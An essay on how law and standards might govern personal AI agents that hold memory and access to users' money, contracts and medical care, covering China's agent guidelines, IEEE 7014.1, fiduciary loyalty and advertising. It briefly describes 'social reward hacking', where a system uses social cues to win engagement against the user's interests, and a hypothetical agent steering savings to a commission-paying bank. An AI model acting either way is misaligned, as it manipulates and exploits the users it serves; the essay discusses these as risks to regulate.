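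A separate trigger based on delegated authority would work better. It could apply when an agent has standing access to a person's money, contracts or medical care. Companies set these permissions and log what their agents do with them, so an auditor could check most cases without reading private conversations or guessing at anyone's state of mind. An emotionally engaging product with such access could fall under both triggers and both sets of duties.

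A company might try to avoid the trigger by making the user approve every action. At ten actions a day, she would have to approve about 11,000 in three years, and would probably stop reading the requests long before then. The trigger should therefore depend on the agent's access to her accounts, whether or not she approves each action.

This would still miss some practical reliance. An agent without access to any account might do all of someone's planning, and she could lose the ability to plan for herself. But lost skills would make a poor legal trigger, because they are hard to measure and people often give them up willingly.

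### When memory is the product

Legislators treat memory as a risk because it can make a chatbot seem like a lasting partner. But an agent needs memory for most of its work, such as keeping track of which scans it has booked.

New York's law for minors illustrates the conflict because it restricts the use of personal information from earlier sessions. An agent could not reorder supplies for a 17-year-old with diabetes based on what she told it last month, unless it could respond only on that topic. Oddly, it could probably use the same facts if they came from her clinic's email, since the New York State Senate's text covers only information "acquired from the user".

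Users want different things from memory at different times. One interviewee was annoyed at having to repeat instructions for an image, but had also started a new conversation to keep an earlier personal problem out of it. Another was happily singing karaoke when an AI companion asked, "are you okay?", two days after a low mood. Guo and colleagues, who conducted the interviews, therefore separate permission to keep a piece of information, permission to use it in a particular context, and permission to mention it. For example, the woman with the agent could let it use her diagnosis to book a scan, but not to start a conversation about her health.

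A prompt called Reconsider tells a model to check, before replying, whether a memory is still accurate, whether the user has permitted its use, whether it adds anything, whether there is a reason to use it now, and how much of it is needed. The model then chooses whether to ignore the memory, use it without mentioning it, mention it, or ask the user first. Across 80 scenarios and five models, two AI judges preferred replies written with Reconsider, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. The advantage was not clear for the GPT and Claude models, and no users rated the replies. A model can also ignore the prompt and use everything in its context.

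*Relic and Gumi* (Verì, 2026) proposes firmer limits. Gumi, a companion, may recall only things the user has confirmed, and each memory has an expiry date and a limit on how often Gumi can bring it up. Signs of distress go to human researchers and are not stored in Gumi's memory. The system can also skip a scheduled message. Verì tested this for about a month on two people, one of them Verì, and parts of the system were not yet fully connected, so the pilot provides almost no evidence about whether the limits work.

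Limits like these suit "I've been feeling low" much better than "I'm allergic to penicillin", which should never expire. Confirming every item would also become tedious over three years. A sensible compromise would set strict limits on raising emotional matters and looser ones on using facts for tasks. Some facts would be hard to sort, though, such as a cancer diagnosis, which affects both her appointments and her mood.

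### China's separate rules for agents

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese agencies issued guidelines on agents, separate from the Measures on human-like services. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a translation. The guidelines call for dividing decisions into three classes: those only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make alone. Users must keep the right to know what an agent does and the final say over what it does, and an agent must not exceed its authorisation. The guidelines also warn of addiction and emotional dependence among minors and older people.

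This is closer to the three-year example than any companion law is, because it deals directly with who decides. But the guidelines mostly tell agencies and companies to develop rules and standards, and they don't specify which decisions belong in which class. Their risk tiers also separate everyday entertainment and office work, which are regulated lightly, largely through self-assessment and industry self-regulation, from sensitive sectors, which can face registration, testing and product recalls. A personal agent that handles a dinner reservation, a bank transfer and a cancer scan in one morning could be hard to place in either tier.

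The woman's final say may not mean much after three years either, because she may no longer understand her finances well enough to judge when to overrule the agent.

Companies have begun to add voluntary commitments. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports a July agreement on personal information. In November, Tencent, Ant, Alibaba, Douyin and others published a broader pact, whose eight commitments include stronger security, better interoperability and protection of users' rights (Caijing's *中国信通院、腾讯、蚂蚁、阿里、抖音等共同起草发布智能体发展自律公约* (2026)). These commitments are self-imposed, so their value depends on whether anyone enforces them.

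### IEEE 7014.1 and socioaffective alignment

The IEEE standard on emulated empathy (IEEE, 2026) applies to general-purpose AI products marketed as empathic partners, companions, co-pilots, agents or assistants. Relabelling a companion as an agent would therefore not take it outside the standard, although coverage still depends partly on how the product is marketed.

According to Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions*, around 70 people worked on the standard's 29 recommendations, which cover a product from first concept to decommissioning. Under the recommendations McStay describes, a company should explain at the start that its system does not feel empathy, repeat this during long sessions, and mark replies that simulate support. It should also look for early signs of dependency and direct distressed users to human help.

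The standard is voluntary, and McStay accepts that it will have little effect until regulators refer to it in codes of practice or purchasing rules. Even then, the explanations may not achieve much, since labels barely changed how people felt about chatbots in the experiments so far. The standard also focuses on emulated empathy, so an agent that wrote impersonally would raise few of those concerns, even if it controlled the same accounts as a warm one.

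Hannah Rose Kirk, Iason Gabriel and colleagues propose a broader aim in *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025). Aligning an AI system usually means making it follow its user's preferences, but a long relationship can change those preferences. Socioaffective alignment concerns how a system behaves while it and its user influence each other. One danger they describe is "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to win approval or engagement at the expense of the user's longer-term interests.

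They base their account on three psychological needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness. This has the advantage of covering both kinds of reliance. The woman with the agent loses competence if she can no longer read a bank statement, autonomy if she cannot leave, and relatedness if she tells the agent about her bad week and stops calling her sister.

It is much better as a design goal than as a legal test, because the needs can conflict. She might gladly forget how to pay bills if it gave her more time with her sister. Someone would have to judge whether she was better off, and the company has an interest in the answer.

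### Loyalty and advertising

Lawyers and trustees owe a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the client's interests ahead of their own, avoid conflicts of interest and make no secret profit. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed similar duties for online companies that hold people's data, calling the companies "information fiduciaries". The Emotional AI Lab lists "fiduciary responsibility" among the subjects of the IEEE standard.

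The comparison fits an agent better than a social network, because the agent acts for its user. Suppose it moves $50,000 of her savings into an account that pays 3%, rather than one that pays 4%, because the first bank gives the company a commission. She loses about $500 a year. A duty of care would mainly concern whether the agent acted competently. A duty of loyalty would require the company to choose the better account, or at least to tell her about the commission and get her consent.

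Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's idea in 2019, arguing that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit from exploiting users. This conflict is serious for a free service that makes money by steering people, but less so for one funded by subscriptions. Critics such as ITIF also consider loyalty too vague. For example, it might not settle whether an agent should refuse when a user tells it to lend money to a nephew who never repays her. Lawyers usually advise the client and then follow lawful instructions, and an agent could do the same. A ban on undisclosed commissions would be even clearer and would prevent much of the likely abuse.

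Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, proposes a related ban on undisclosed promotion in emotional or relational conversations. People in such conversations reasonably believe they are not in a market, and an advertisement that looks like friendly advice exploits that belief. Figueroa accepts that the loss from any one advertisement may look trivial, but argues that the effect at scale could be transformative.

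One objection is that consumer law already restricts hidden advertising, and Figueroa relies partly on that law. Another is that disclosure may not reduce the influence of a recommendation from something the user trusts. A complete ban on advertising would avoid that problem but could end free services that poorer users depend on.

A rule that covers only conversation is too narrow for agents. An agent can promote a pharmacy without mentioning it, by sending every prescription there. The rule would have to cover paid influence over what an agent does as well as what it writes.

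### Taking the memory elsewhere, and notice of changes

A right to export memory would make it easier to switch agents. China's Measures include a right to copy data, but only for the services they cover. EU data protection law has a broader right to move personal data between services. That right covers data people provided, but generally not conclusions a company drew from it. The woman might be able to take her list of appointments but not the agent's inference that she copes badly with early ones.

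An export file would also be very sensitive. It might contain her account details, her diagnosis and her sister's illness, and her sister never agreed to any of it. A rival agent might not be able to use the file well, and she would have to give that agent access to her bank and clinic again. The file also wouldn't restore any skills she had lost. These are reasons to require secure transfers in a common format, and the interoperability work in China's industry pact could help with that.

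Notice before an agent changes or closes is important whether people rely on it emotionally or for practical tasks. Figueroa mentions a group of Chinese women who suffered psychological distress when a "boyfriend app" closed abruptly in 2023. If an agent closed that abruptly, its user could also miss a tax payment. Useful notice would therefore include a list of unfinished tasks and scheduled payments, and the old agent should keep working long enough for the user to hand them over.

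Companies can't always give notice before they change or close an agent. A flaw that lets strangers empty bank accounts needs fixing the same day, and a bankrupt start-up may have no money to keep its servers running. China's Measures allow for this by accepting prompt notice afterwards when advance notice is impossible. If the duty covered every update as well as closures, users would ignore most of the messages. A narrower duty could apply when a change affects what the agent remembers, what it can do with the user's accounts or how it behaves towards the user.
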